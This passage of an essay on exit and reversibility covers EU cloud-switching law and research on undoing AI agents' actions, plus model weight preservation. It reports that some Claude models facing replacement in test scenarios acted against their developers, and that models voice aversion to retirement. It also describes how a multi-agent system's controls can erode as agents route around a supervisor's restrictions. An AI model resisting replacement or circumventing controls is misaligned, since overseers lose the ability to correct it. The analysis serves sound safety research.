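The European Union has also tried to make exit practical by law. Its Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, covers companies that rent out computing power, storage and software over the internet. Their contracts must let a customer start switching with no more than two months' notice. The move should then take at most 30 days, or up to seven months if the provider can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. The customer may extend this period once. During the move, the old provider must keep the service running and help the customer switch. The customer then has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data.

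The Act limits switching fees to the provider's direct costs until 12 January 2027 and bans them after that. It also requires companies that rent out basic infrastructure, such as servers and networks, to take reasonable steps to help the customer get equivalent results from the new provider. Most other providers must offer open interfaces and, where there is no common standard, export the customer's data in a widely used format. But no provider has to develop new technology or reveal trade secrets. A customer whose software relies on a feature that only one provider offers can take its data away but will have to rebuild the software.

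The fee ban probably won't change much for most customers. According to TechRound, Amazon says most of its customers already pay nothing to transfer data, because the first 100 gigabytes each month are free. Microsoft charges at cost, and Google has gone further than the Act requires by dropping its charges for customers who use two clouds in parallel. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, Britain's competition authority blamed the rarity of switching partly on transfer costs, but also on differences between services and the complexity of moving. The last two are like the £850,000 in the city's case, which the fee ban did not affect.

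There is no good evidence yet on whether the Act has led more customers to switch. The finding that fewer than 1% of cloud customers change provider in a year comes from Britain, and from before the Act applied. The European Commission has until 12 September 2028 to evaluate the Act's effects. A low switching rate wouldn't prove that the Act had failed, because customers who can credibly threaten to leave may get a better price without switching. *Cloud services market study final report*, by Britain's communications regulator Ofcom, stresses the importance of customers being able to make such a threat. The evaluation should therefore also look at what happens to customers who ask for better terms.

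The rules may soon get weaker for older contracts. The Commission's Digital Omnibus package, proposed in November 2025, would exempt providers from most of the switching duties under contracts signed by 12 September 2025 if they had largely adapted the service to one customer or were small or medium-sized firms. The exemptions would last until those contracts expired. They wouldn't cover basic infrastructure, and the ban on switching fees would still apply. Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026) reports that draft opinions from two committees of the European Parliament would delete these exemptions because they could prolong lock-in and tempt providers to relabel ordinary services as custom-made.

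A draft that member governments discussed in June 2026 would also expressly let providers charge proportionate penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early. In the city's case, a penalty of £100,000 would be twice the transfer fee that the law had abolished. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* points out that nobody has settled whether customers can end such contracts early or can only take their data elsewhere. A customer who moved its data but had to keep paying the old provider would gain very little. The governments agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), but the Parliament has yet to adopt one, so the original rules still apply.

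### People with no useful way out

The city could change supplier if moving were cheap enough, but some arrangements affect people wherever they go. Hirschman gave the example of education in 1970: parents can take their child out of a bad state school, but they will still live and work among people who went there. The same is true of clean air, national defence and an economy that no longer needs human labour. Someone who refuses to use AI still has to compete for a living with firms that use it. Only voice can help in these cases, so it matters a great deal if the people best at using it can buy themselves a partial escape.

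People born into an arrangement never chose it, and staying doesn't show that they accept it. In 1748 the philosopher David Hume mocked the idea that a peasant consents to a government by not emigrating, when he speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea.

Upbringing can also remove the means of leaving. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the United States Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14. Amish adults are free to leave their community, but those who leave have less schooling than most of the people competing for the same jobs. Justice William Douglas objected that the court should have asked what the children wanted.

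The political theorist Chandran Kukathas argues that a liberal state should leave communities alone, even illiberal ones, as long as their members are free to go. Susan Moller Okin replied that the members with the most reason to leave are often the least able to, because girls in many traditional groups get less education than boys and marry young. Her reply seems right, and it means that a community's freedom to run itself should depend partly on what it teaches its children about life elsewhere.

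Under a single world government, no one could leave for another country. Everyone would be like the man in Hume's example who is carried onto a ship asleep and can't leave without drowning. The government could let people move between provinces with different laws, but only for as long as it chose to.

### Several societies instead of one

One safeguard is to make sure that several different societies survive. Fin Moorhouse's case for a deal between the United States and China, written for Forethought, relied partly on this idea, since even two systems would let people compare results. But if both powers closed their borders, their citizens could see a better life elsewhere and be unable to move there. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 gives everyone the right to leave any country, but no right to enter another, apart from a right to seek asylum. A plan for plural societies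 would therefore need at least some of them to promise to take people in.

Societies built on easy exit have existed. Hirschman describes how families among the Nambikwara of Brazil would join another band if they found their chief too demanding or bad at providing food. The arrangement lasted a long time, though the bands constantly split and re-formed. It depended on plenty of unoccupied land, and the bands could not withstand centralised states that made leaving harder. Hirschman adds that empty land could instead make exit harder where lords already had power over labourers. The lords had a reason to enslave workers who could otherwise leave and farm for themselves. Easy exit doesn't by itself prevent conquest or confinement, so a world of several societies would need some defence against any member that attempted either.

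The most serious objection to making exit possible is that the powerful find it easiest to leave and can use this to avoid duties they share with everyone else. Montesquieu and Adam Smith both thought that movable wealth restrained kings, who would drive it abroad if they seized or overtaxed it. Hirschman thought this was still true of arbitrary rulers, but that by the 1970s capital was often fleeing governments that wanted to tax the rich more fairly or share out the gains from growth. The threat of capital flight alone could stop a reform, and he thought it worked best against small countries, since owners of capital in the largest ones had nowhere better to go and had to argue their case at home.

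Suppose a government needs £60,000 a year from two residents, an investor and a doctor. A neighbouring country would tax each of them £5,000. Moving would cost the investor the equivalent of £10,000 a year. It would cost the doctor the equivalent of £40,000, because she would have to requalify and leave her family. The investor will leave if the government charges them more than £15,000, so the doctor has to pay the other £45,000, however much richer the investor is.

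Governments can respond by agreeing not to undercut one another on tax. In 2021 more than 130 countries backed a minimum tax of 15% on large multinational companies, though American companies later won an exemption from its main charges. Such agreements make it harder for the rich to escape taxes, but they also make societies more alike, which gives people less choice between them.

A government can also charge people for leaving. The United States taxes some wealthy people who give up their citizenship as if they had sold everything they owned the day before, so they pay tax on gains they made while they were citizens. In 1972 the Soviet Union began charging emigrants who had degrees for the cost of their education, which could come to several years' pay. Both governments could say they were only asking for what people owed, but few people are unable to pay the American charge, because it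 depends on how much they have gained, whereas most of those who wanted to leave the Soviet Union could not afford theirs.

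## Restoring an earlier state

Leaving an arrangement doesn't undo what it has already done. Suppose the city's automated system wrongly stopped a woman's benefits of £800 a month for three months. Even if the city changed supplier the next day, she would still be £2,400 short. If she had lived on savings, paying the arrears would put her back where she was. If her landlord had evicted her and let the flat to someone else, the city could pay for a different flat. That would be *compensation*, which makes up for effects that nobody can fully undo.

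### What exact restoration requires

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three requirements for undoing an AI agent's action exactly:

- Someone has recorded the earlier state in full, in a version history or a copy made before the action.
- The actor can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

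People may know from a log of past actions what needs to be undone but have no way to undo it. For example, a bank can see from its records exactly where a mistaken payment went, but it can't take the money out of a stranger's account at another bank, and the stranger may have spent it.

They sort agents' actions into five classes:

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule for the agent |
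|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since nothing changed | Reading a file | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the recorded state | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then tell someone |
| R2, compensable | A further step with an acceptable result and a known, limited cost | Creating a database table, which may leave a small trace when deleted | Ask, or keep to an agreed budget |
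| R3, hard to recover | A person's help, an outside process or open-ended effort | Closing a browser tab that holds unsaved text | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall it or make up for it | Sending a message to outsiders | Never act alone |

A message to outsiders is R4 even if the sender can delete it, because somebody may have read it. The classes measure how recoverable an action is, not how much harm it does. Sending a thank-you note is irreversible but harmless, while an R2 action can do serious damage before anyone compensates for it.

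An agent's operator can lower a tool's class by having the system save a copy first. If the save fails, the original class applies again. Saving a copy can't lower the class of a disclosure. Any tool the system doesn't recognise counts as R4.

### Draft labels and a second opinion

Waghmare and Sufi, with help from AI, drafted labels for 536 tools on 20 servers that connect AI agents to files, databases and online services. They labeled 333 tools as changing nothing (R0). Of the other 203, they labeled 115 (57%) as irreversible (R4) and only 31 (15%) as restorable.

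Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. He agreed with the draft on 75, put 67 in a higher class and put six in a lower one. The sample included every tool from the two rarest classes, which were also the hardest to judge. Weighting the results by how common each class is would raise agreement to about 74%, mainly because tools that only read are easy to recognise.

The disagreement was greatest over exact restoration. Sufi left only one of the 31 restorable tools in R1 and moved the other 30 to higher classes. Some of these differences depend on whether, for example, an automatic notification to a colleague counts as being seen by an outsider. The review isn't an independent check, because Sufi is a coauthor and approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI system had proposed them. But it suggests that an "undo" button often comes with a condition that people notice when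 they look closely.

Whether an unsaved draft can be recovered after closing a browser tab can depend on the browser and the type of editor. In tests with invented text, reopening the tab restored a plain-text draft in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, while a draft in a formatted-text editor was lost in all three. Any single reversibility label for "close tab" would therefore be wrong in some of these cases.

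The classes also wouldn't have reduced the number of approval requests. Waghmare and Sufi applied them to recordings of 1,209 ordinary agent runs. A gate based on the classes would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a rule that required it before every change.

### The later-writer problem

Restoring a saved copy can destroy work that somebody did after the mistake. For example, an agent saves a copy of a report at nine o'clock, then wrongly changes a budget in the first paragraph from £40,000 to £4,000. At ten, a colleague rewrites the second paragraph. At eleven, someone notices the budget error and restores the nine o'clock copy. The budget is right again, but the colleague's rewrite is gone. A program that checked the file against the saved copy would report success, because the two match.

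Waghmare and Sufi tried three ways of undoing an agent's edit on four small test files:

| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole copy | Restore only if nobody has edited since | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Colleague edited another paragraph | Colleague's work erased | Left for a person to decide | Mistake removed, colleague's work kept |
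| Colleague edited the same line | Colleague's work erased | Left for a person to decide | Left for a person to decide |

A three-way merge compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, then reverses only the agent's changes. In the example, it would correct the budget and keep the new second paragraph. If the colleague had rewritten the budget line to say "£4,000 for two posts", the merge couldn't identify which words depended on the mistake, so it would leave the line unchanged.

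The same problem appeared in Git, a program that stores successive versions of files. When an agent saved a version and a contributor then saved another on top of it, the command to go back one version removed the contributor's version and kept the agent's. Even when nobody else was involved, the documented undo failed if the agent had been in the middle of merging two lines of work, because the record of the unfinished merge disappeared.

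In the database trials, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone had added to it later. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. A more careful method reversed an update only if the row still held the value the agent had written. This preserved later edits, but it left the mistake in place if someone had since changed the same row.

People who ask for a mistake to be undone usually want the state that would exist now if the mistake had never happened, which can differ from the state just before the mistake. Krakovna and colleagues faced the same choice of baseline when designing their reachability penalties. Anyone testing a restoration therefore has to check that the mistake is gone and that everyone else's later work remains.

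All these trials used invented files and databases, with edits made one at a time. Waghmare and Sufi chose the cases to test particular claims, so the results can't show how often undoing fails in real use. They also didn't test restoring a file while a colleague is typing in it.

### Checkpoints, sagas and undo stacks

Engineers have several ways to return an AI agent to an earlier state. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the agent's working state. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores an agent's context, files and other surroundings, and adds a memory of the earlier attempts. Without that memory, the agent might repeat the same mistake.

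A checkpoint can't restore anything outside the system that made it. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) returned an agent to a point before a simulated payment, and it paid again in all ten runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews several newer methods that track effects outside the system, and concludes that none removes the need to reconcile those that have already occurred.

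To handle effects outside the system, engineers often borrow the *Saga pattern*, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed for databases in 1987. They divided a long job into short steps and paired each with a compensating step. If the job fails partway, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order. Suppose an agent books a flight, then a hotel, then finds no hire car is available. It cancels the hotel for free and the flight for a £40 fee. The saga has compensated for the bookings but hasn't restored the original state, because the traveller is £40 poorer.

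*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system called SagaLLM writes the compensating steps when it plans the job, while another, STRATUS, has a dedicated agent that keeps an *undo stack*. This is a list of actions that the system always reverses starting with the latest. The order matters because later actions often depend on earlier ones. If an agent creates a folder and then moves a file into it, deleting the folder first could destroy the file. But a stack that lists only the agent's own actions can't protect a file that somebody else has put in the folder.

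### Changing the instructions halfway

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) studies what an agent should undo when its user changes the instructions during a task. It divides the agent's state into its context, which the system can always cut back to an earlier point, and the changes it has made in the world, which may be impossible to reverse.

They then classify each action by whether it leaves the world unchanged, can be reversed exactly, can only be compensated for, or can't be undone at all. From these definitions they prove that an agent given new instructions can't always avoid the effects of its earlier actions. If the new instructions conflict with an email the agent has sent, it must at least send a correction, and if they conflict with a payment that has settled, it can't fully satisfy them. The proof does little more than restate the definitions, but it usefully shows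 that making payments recallable takes a change to the payment service, such as a cancellation period, rather than a cleverer agent.

One method finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new instructions and can't be exactly reversed. It goes back to just before that action, reverses or compensates for what came after, and continues from there. In one test, a user changed an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue. The agent kept eight completed steps, compensated for one, and replanned the rest.

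They compared this with four alternatives, using 144 runs of each. Another language model scored the results from 1 to 5.

| Response to the new instructions | Quality | Completed actions thrown away | Text processed (thousands of tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew them from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 77 |
| Go back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 137 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 117 |
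| Carry on without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 | 137 |
| Ignore them | 1.99 | 0 | 110 |

Going back to the earliest conflict did about as well as a full restart and discarded 14.6 times fewer completed actions. But it processed about 17% more text than the restart, so it didn't save computing. The tools were simulated, so the test didn't include complications such as a hotel refusing to cancel or a guest having already bought a train ticket. Zhai and colleagues also treat deleting a file as the exact inverse of creating it, but if someone else has written in the file since, deleting it erases their work too.

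### Looking for the way back first

POLAR looks for a way to undo an action before the agent takes it. A person first writes down which tools can reverse or compensate for which others. When the agent is about to change something, the program searches these rules for a sequence of steps that would undo it, and gives each step a score:

- *w* if the step exactly reverses the change
- *w*(1 − *l*) if it only compensates
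- 0 if nothing can undo the change

Here *w* is how confident the person is in the rule, and *l* is a weight for what would still be lost, such as a cancellation fee. The sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and the program blocks the action if that score is below 0.80. With a *w* of 0.95, a compensating step with an *l* of 0.1 scores 0.855 and passes. If *l* is 0.2, the step scores 0.76 and the program blocks the action.

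Kang and colleagues tested this with six language models doing simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six airline agents gained between 0.11 and 0.18, while the two strongest did worse. Five of the six shop agents also did worse, probably because the program blocked returns and exchanges that were hard to undo but that customers were entitled to request.

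Even the airline gains may not come from the search. In a separate test with one model, the full version gained 0.080, while a version that blocked nearly every change because its rules contained almost no usable inverses gained 0.087. A weak agent may do better simply because something stops it from acting. The scores also measured only completed tasks, not whether a blocked action would have done harm.

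### How rare rollback is

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on AI agents that carry information from one task to the next. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and only 27 offered any form of rollback. None of the works from before 2025 offered it, compared with 9.5% of those from 2026. None of the 435 reported how often recovery from corrupted stored information succeeded, or what it cost.

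The 27 works cover three different tasks:

- *Internal rollback* corrects what the agent has stored, such as a false note about a customer. Deleting the note may not be enough if the agent has already copied it into a summary.
- *Workflow rollback* deals with a job that stopped halfway, as a saga does.
- *External rollback* undoes something that has already happened outside, such as a payment.

Ding and colleagues think external rollback is the rarest of the three. It also matters most, since no change to an agent's memory can bring back money it has sent. The figure of 27 is approximate, because two people who separately coded a sample agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that either had marked as offering rollback. But even if the true number were three times as high, it would be less than a third of the number of works on retrieval.

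### Old towns and wetlands

The three requirements also apply outside software. German forces destroyed more than 85% of Warsaw's historic centre in 1944. After the war, Poles rebuilt the Old Town using pre-war surveys, photographs and eighteenth-century paintings. They had good records and the power to use them, so the streets today are much like the old ones. They couldn't restore the community, because so many of its members were dead.

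Nobody has a full record of an ecosystem, so ecologists usually judge a restored site by comparing it with a similar site that people have left largely undisturbed. In 2012 David Moreno-Mateos and colleagues combined data from 621 wetlands around the world that people had restored or created. Even a century later, measures of the plants and animals living there averaged 26% below those at undisturbed sites, and measures of how the wetlands processed and stored substances such as carbon averaged 23% below.

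Wetlands recovered faster if they were large, in warm climates, or had water flowing through from rivers or tides. Moreno-Mateos and colleagues suggest that recovery fell short because it may be very slow, or because the wetlands may have settled into a different state, as Holling thought the herring of Lake Erie had. The data can't fully distinguish these explanations, since they mostly compare sites of different ages instead of following the same sites for a hundred years.

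The difference matters when governments treat restoration as a replacement. In the United States, a developer can often get permission to fill in a wetland by restoring or creating another elsewhere. If the new wetland remains 26% short of the original, the developer would need about 135 hectares to make up for 100. That calculation assumes more land can make up for poorer land, which is false for a species that never returns. The new wetland is compensation for the old one, and the people and animals that depended on the old one may get nothing from it.

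### Stored copies of retired AI models

AI companies regularly withdraw old models, but they can keep a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that determine how it responds. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases, and of those it uses significantly in-house, for at least as long as the company exists. It said this would avoid irreversibly ruling out any options.

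One of Anthropic's reasons was safety, because in fictional test scenarios some Claude models that faced replacement and had no other recourse acted against their developers' wishes. Anthropic also interviews each model before retirement and records any preferences it expresses, but doesn't promise to act on them. In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, Starlight (2026) objects to companies' practice of retiring models, citing evidence that many models, especially older Claude models, express a strong aversion to it.

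Keeping a copy of a model is much cheaper than keeping the model in use. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but left it available to paying users, and to developers on request. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in line with their number, and it doesn't promise to do the same for others. In *Model deprecations*, it says only that it hopes to make other retired models public again at some point. Until then, researchers can't use them for comparisons.

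A company that has a model's weights can restore it quickly if it wants to. ITPro's *OpenAI admits 'losing access to GPT‑4o will feel frustrating' for users* reports that OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it after users protested. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that the company withdrew it from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users were still choosing it, though developers could still use it.

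The users had lost something they valued and could not restore it themselves. In October 2026 the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that some of them were asking OpenAI to adopt an archive policy and release the model's weights. Anyone with suitable computers could then run GPT-4o without the company's consent. But OpenAI could never take the weights back if the release turned out to be a mistake, so restoring users' access this way would be irreversible by Waghmare and Sufi's standard.

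A stored copy may also stop working if nobody tries it. Readers discussing *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* suggested restarting old models periodically, and one pointed out that this would cost more if the software they depend on was hard to install. After 20 years, a company might still have all of a model's weights but no machine that could run them. Regular restarts would reveal the problem while engineers who knew the old software were still around to fix it.

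Even a perfect copy restores only the model. It would know nothing of events after its training, and its former users might have rebuilt their work around something else. If a newer model had spent two years approving bad loans, going back to the old one would stop further bad approvals, but the borrowers would still owe the money. Researchers could also no longer observe how people behaved with the old model when it was new.

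### Secrets, lives, species and trust

Some losses can't be reversed no matter how much money is spent. Secrecy is one example, because people can't be made to forget what they have learned. In 2014 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that people can sometimes make a search engine remove links to pages about them. This makes the pages harder to find, but anyone who has read them still knows what they said. Sometimes the disclosed information can be made useless, as when a bank cancels a stolen card number and issues a new one. This remedy isn't available for leaked genetic data, because a person's genome can't be replaced.

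A person who has died cannot even be compensated for the loss. Since 1973, American authorities have exonerated about 200 people sentenced to death. Those still alive could leave prison, but nobody could return the years they had spent there. When evidence of innocence appears after an execution, the state can only clear the person's name and pay the family.

Frozen cells from one animal preserve its genes, but that is not enough to restore a species. The last bucardo, a wild goat from the Pyrenees, died in January 2000. Scientists had kept some of her cells and produced a clone in 2003, but it died within minutes because of a lung defect. Even a healthy clone would have had no male to breed with, since all the cells came from one female, and no herd to teach her how bucardos live.

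Someone who loses another's trust can regain it, but not without the other's cooperation. Suppose a customer knows that a reliable supplier breaks 1% of its promises and an unreliable one breaks 20%, and is 95% sure that hers is reliable. After one broken promise, she should be only about 49% sure. Each promise the supplier then keeps multiplies the odds that it is reliable by 0.99/0.80, so it has to keep 15 in a row before she is 95% sure again. It can't do that if she takes her business elsewhere after the first breach.

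From 1932 to 1972, the United States Public Health Service observed hundreds of Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, without treating them. In 1974 the government agreed to a settlement of about $10 million, and President Clinton apologised in 1997. In 2018 Marcella Alsan and Marianne Wanamaker estimated that news of the study had made Black men elsewhere less willing to see doctors, and had cut their life expectancy at age 45 by up to a year and a half. Most of those men received nothing from the settlement because they had not been in the study.

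## Designing whole systems to stay reversible

Some losses can't be reversed, so people who want to keep their choices open have to plan for correction while they are still designing a system. They can change it most easily at that stage, but they also know least about what it will do. David Collingridge called this the *dilemma of control* in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*.

### Decisions that are easy to correct

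Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today the harm is obvious, but too much else depends on cars for anyone to change them quickly. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds a political reason: by the time the harm is clear, groups with an interest in keeping the technology have formed.

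Collingridge didn't expect better forecasts to solve the dilemma, so he looked for ways to make later changes cheaper. He called a decision *corrigible*, a word AI researchers use more narrowly, if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage and is quick and cheap to put right. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe several other pieces of his advice:

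- Keep a range of technical options in use.
- Choose systems that still perform nearly as well after a mistaken decision.
- If the cost of a remedy is unknown, prefer options with low fixed costs.
- Be wary of large units, long construction times and specialised infrastructure.
- Expose experts' favoured projects to outside criticism.

Say an electricity company expects to need another 1,000 megawatts within ten years. One large power station would cost £4 billion, all committed at the start. Ten small ones would cost £500 million each, and the company could build them one at a time as demand grew. If all the demand appears, the large station saves £1 billion. If the company needs only 300 megawatts, it can stop after three small stations and save £2.5 billion. The small stations are therefore cheaper on average if the chance of low demand is above about 29%.

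A company that builds too much capacity may never find out. Collingridge described a *hedging circle*, in which planners set their demand forecasts high to avoid shortages and build to match. Consumers then use more because supply is plentiful, and the growth in demand makes the forecast look right.

Croy objects that keeping mistakes correctable costs money, and that early on nobody can tell how much to spend on it. In 1908, for example, nobody could have put a price on monitoring air pollution. He adds that every decision closes some options and opens others, so people need some ability to predict in order to know which options are desirable. He would always have some easily corrected designs under development, but wouldn't require every design to be easy to correct.

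This is a good objection to calculations like the one above, since the company doesn't know whether the chance of low demand is 10% or 50%. But it does know that one design commits £4 billion before anyone has learned anything and the other £500 million.

### A control that stops working

A system that starts out easy to control may become harder to control. *From Emergence to Reversibility*, by Zhengye Han and Linda Ng Boyle, shows how this can happen in the logistics system described earlier. Its AI agents plan routes, check them, send out lorries and repair communications. At first, every dispatch needs a new route, so a supervisor can close a region by withholding routes into it.

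The agents then get better at their work. Route checkers start saving the routes they have approved, and repair agents learn to restore broken relays. When the supervisor next tries to close a region, a checker sends an old plan through a repaired relay and a lorry drives into the region. No agent has exceeded its permissions, because the original design treats a plan as valid once an agent has checked it. Deliveries have also become faster, so the company would have seen only an improvement in its usual figures.

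Han and Boyle distinguish between what creates an ability, what sustains it and what permits its effects. Fresh routes created the ability to dispatch lorries, but stored plans and repaired relays now sustain it, so withholding routes no longer stops dispatch. The supervisor could instead install a gate that lets a lorry leave only if there is a current authorisation for its destination. Better planning alone wouldn't weaken the gate, because the gate controls permission to act.

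The *feasible set* contains all the authorised interventions that meet both of the limits described earlier, a ceiling ε on the risk of the forbidden effect and a floor *u* for the useful work that continues. Suppose ε is 1%, *u* is 90%, and the possible interventions perform as follows:

| Intervention | Risk at first | Risk after the agents learn | Other deliveries that continue |
|---|---|---|---|
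| Withhold routes | 0.5% | 30% | 97% |
| Use the dispatch gate | 0.8% | 0.8% | 93% |
| Shut everything down | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the company has built the gate, the set still contains one intervention after the agents have learned. If it hasn't, the set is empty, even though the supervisor can withhold routes as before. The aim is to keep the set from becoming empty as the system grows, much as the manager of Martin's lake had to stay inside the viability kernel.

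### Handing over control in time

A *control handoff* replaces an old control before it fails. The supervisor first checks that the new control blocks the forbidden effect without stopping too much useful work, gets the authority to use it, and transfers any restrictions already in force. The supervisor retires the old control only after completing these steps.

It is hard to know when to start building the gate. If withholding routes has a 10% chance of losing its effect in any month, and the gate takes three months to build and test, there is a 27% chance that withholding routes will stop working before the gate is ready, even if work starts today. If the supervisor waits for the old control to fail before starting, there will be a gap of at least three months. The failure may also go unnoticed until someone needs to close a region, so it would make sense to practise closing regions while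 nothing is wrong.

A repair agent can undo a restriction by accident. If the supervisor has deliberately cut a relay, the agent can't distinguish the cut from a fault, so it repairs the link. Han and Boyle suggest that repair agents should only propose repairs, and that a separate process, which the agents can't modify, should approve them.

They also propose a written *revocability record* for each control, listing what the control blocks, what it assumes about how the agents might adapt, the evidence that it works, the service it must preserve, and the events that should trigger a new check. The gate works only if every dispatch passes through it, so its record would list adding a relay and delegating the authority to dispatch as events that trigger a new check. Anyone proposing an update would have to state beforehand which controls it might weaken.

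Good records matter even when a control works. If an agent delegates its authority and nobody logs it, the control may still block everything it should, but the supervisor has no grounds for relying on it. The agents' own reports can't replace the missing log, because the agents are the ones being restricted.

Han and Boyle propose a research agenda and report no experiments. They suggest copying one group of agents into several branches, letting each branch store and delegate different things, and then giving every branch the same order to stop. Until someone runs this test, nobody knows how often growing systems lose their controls or how much useful work would be lost by using the replacements. If the branches turned out alike, a simple gate might be enough.

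### Three powers to withhold from AI

Wesley Shu and Peng Wei would instead set fixed limits on what AI systems may do. In *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, they draw three boundaries:

- **Irreversible decisions.** AI has no authority to carry out decisions that would be very costly to reverse, such as using military force or shutting down critical infrastructure.
- **Critical resources.** AI doesn't directly control things like weapons, energy systems, large computing clusters or privileged passwords.
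- **Self-expansion.** AI can't increase its own permissions, abilities or number of copies faster than a limit ε, unless someone outside approves.

They then offer a theorem that a system within these boundaries stays under human control. They measure an AI system's control by multiplying four numbers: how many decisions it makes, how much each matters, how widely each takes effect, and the share of them it may put into effect with no real means of outside reversal. According to the theorem, a system within the boundaries always scores lower than the most powerful human institution.

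Most of that conclusion is already in the assumptions. The proof considers only the areas that the boundaries cover, where the AI has no authority and people must approve everything important, so people are in control there.

Elsewhere the theorem can fail. Suppose the city's benefits system makes 10,000 decisions a day, each with an impact of 1 and a reach of 1, and half of them take effect without real review. Its score is 5,000. The council makes ten decisions a day, each with an impact of 100 and a reach of 1, and all are final, so its score is 1,000. Even though the system stayed within all three boundaries, its score is five times the council's.

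The third boundary also limits only the speed of expansion. A system allowed to add 1% of its original capacity each year can double its capacity in a century and keep growing indefinitely. Shu and Wei would need to limit total capacity to get the upper bound they claim.

The boundaries may still be good rules, since a ban on AI launching missiles can be worth having without a theorem to support it. But many small decisions can together have an irreversible result, even if each could be reversed on its own. Shu and Wei describe how an organisation might automate recommendations, then low-risk actions, then exceptions, with a clear saving at each step. By the end it may have dismissed everyone who could do the work by hand, leaving it unable to manage without the AI, even though the AI never made an irreversible decision.

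Han and Boyle's question also applies to the boundaries. An AI that is banned from firing a weapon could still write the report that an officer has 30 seconds to act on. The ban would remain in force, but the officer would have only nominal control over the decision.

### Burying waste reversibly

France is trying to build reversibility into Cigéo, a planned repository that is meant to become permanent. It would hold the country's most dangerous radioactive waste about 500 metres underground, in a bed of clay near the village of Bure. Few of the radioactive substances should ever reach the edge of the clay, and those that do should take hundreds of thousands of years.

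French law requires the repository to be reversible. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2023-1066 QPC* (2023) sets out the legal definition, under which successive generations must be able either to continue building and operating the repository in stages or to reconsider earlier choices and manage the waste differently. Besides the possibility of retrieving waste, the law calls for gradual construction, an adaptable design and flexible operation, so its idea of reversibility is closer to goal revision than to restoration.

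The authorisation must set a period of at least 100 years during which the repository stays reversible. Officials must review how this is working at least every five years. ASNR's *Avis n° 2025-AV-016* (2025), the opinion of the nuclear safety authority, gives the planned dates for the main stages:

| Planned date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 2028 | Earthworks begin |
| About 2035 | Digging of the shafts and ramps begins |
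| About 2050 | A pilot phase with real waste begins |
| After the pilot phase | The government presents a bill on the terms of reversibility, and the safety authority decides on full operation |
| About 2150 | Dismantling and closure begin |

During the pilot phase, every package must remain easy to retrieve, and the operator must test retrieval. Only a new law can permit final closure.

In the 2023 case, environmental groups argued that the law left later generations unable to reverse the decision after 100 years. The court agreed that legislators must preserve those generations' freedom of choice. But it upheld the law because of these safeguards and because legislators also wanted to avoid leaving the whole burden of the waste to their descendants. Global Chance (2024), a French group that writes on energy, objects that the court took Cigéo's reversibility for granted.

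The latest official cost estimate is €33.36 billion. Révolution Énergétique's *Déchets nucléaires* reports that this is about €8 billion more than the 2016 estimate, which used 2012 prices. Prices have since risen 20% to 30%, depending on the type of work, so inflation would account for roughly €5 billion to €7.5 billion of the increase.

A right to retrieve waste is of little use to later generations if they can't afford the retrieval. If retrieval would cost €5 billion a century from now, a fund earning 1% a year above inflation would need about €1.85 billion today.

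A public inquiry in the summer of 2026 received 1,528 contributions in favour of Cigéo and 1,548 against. According to La Gazette France's *Enquête publique Cigéo*, the commissioners then backed the project with two reservations. They want the five-yearly reviews to go to parliament and the pilot phase to be limited to 6,000 packages and a restricted area underground. The government still has to issue the decree authorising construction, which may come in 2027 or 2028.

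The Commission nationale d'évaluation, an official scientific panel, recommended setting no limit on packages at this stage in its *Rapport sur le dossier de demande d'autorisation de création du centre Cigéo* (2025). It also wanted the operator to keep burying waste while officials assessed the pilot phase, because an idle site might lose the ability to operate. But if the site took 1,000 packages a year and the assessment lasted four years, legislators would have 4,000 more packages to consider by the end of it. Staff could perhaps keep their skills by practising with dummy packages, which the operator already plans to use before the waste arrives.

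### When to close the door

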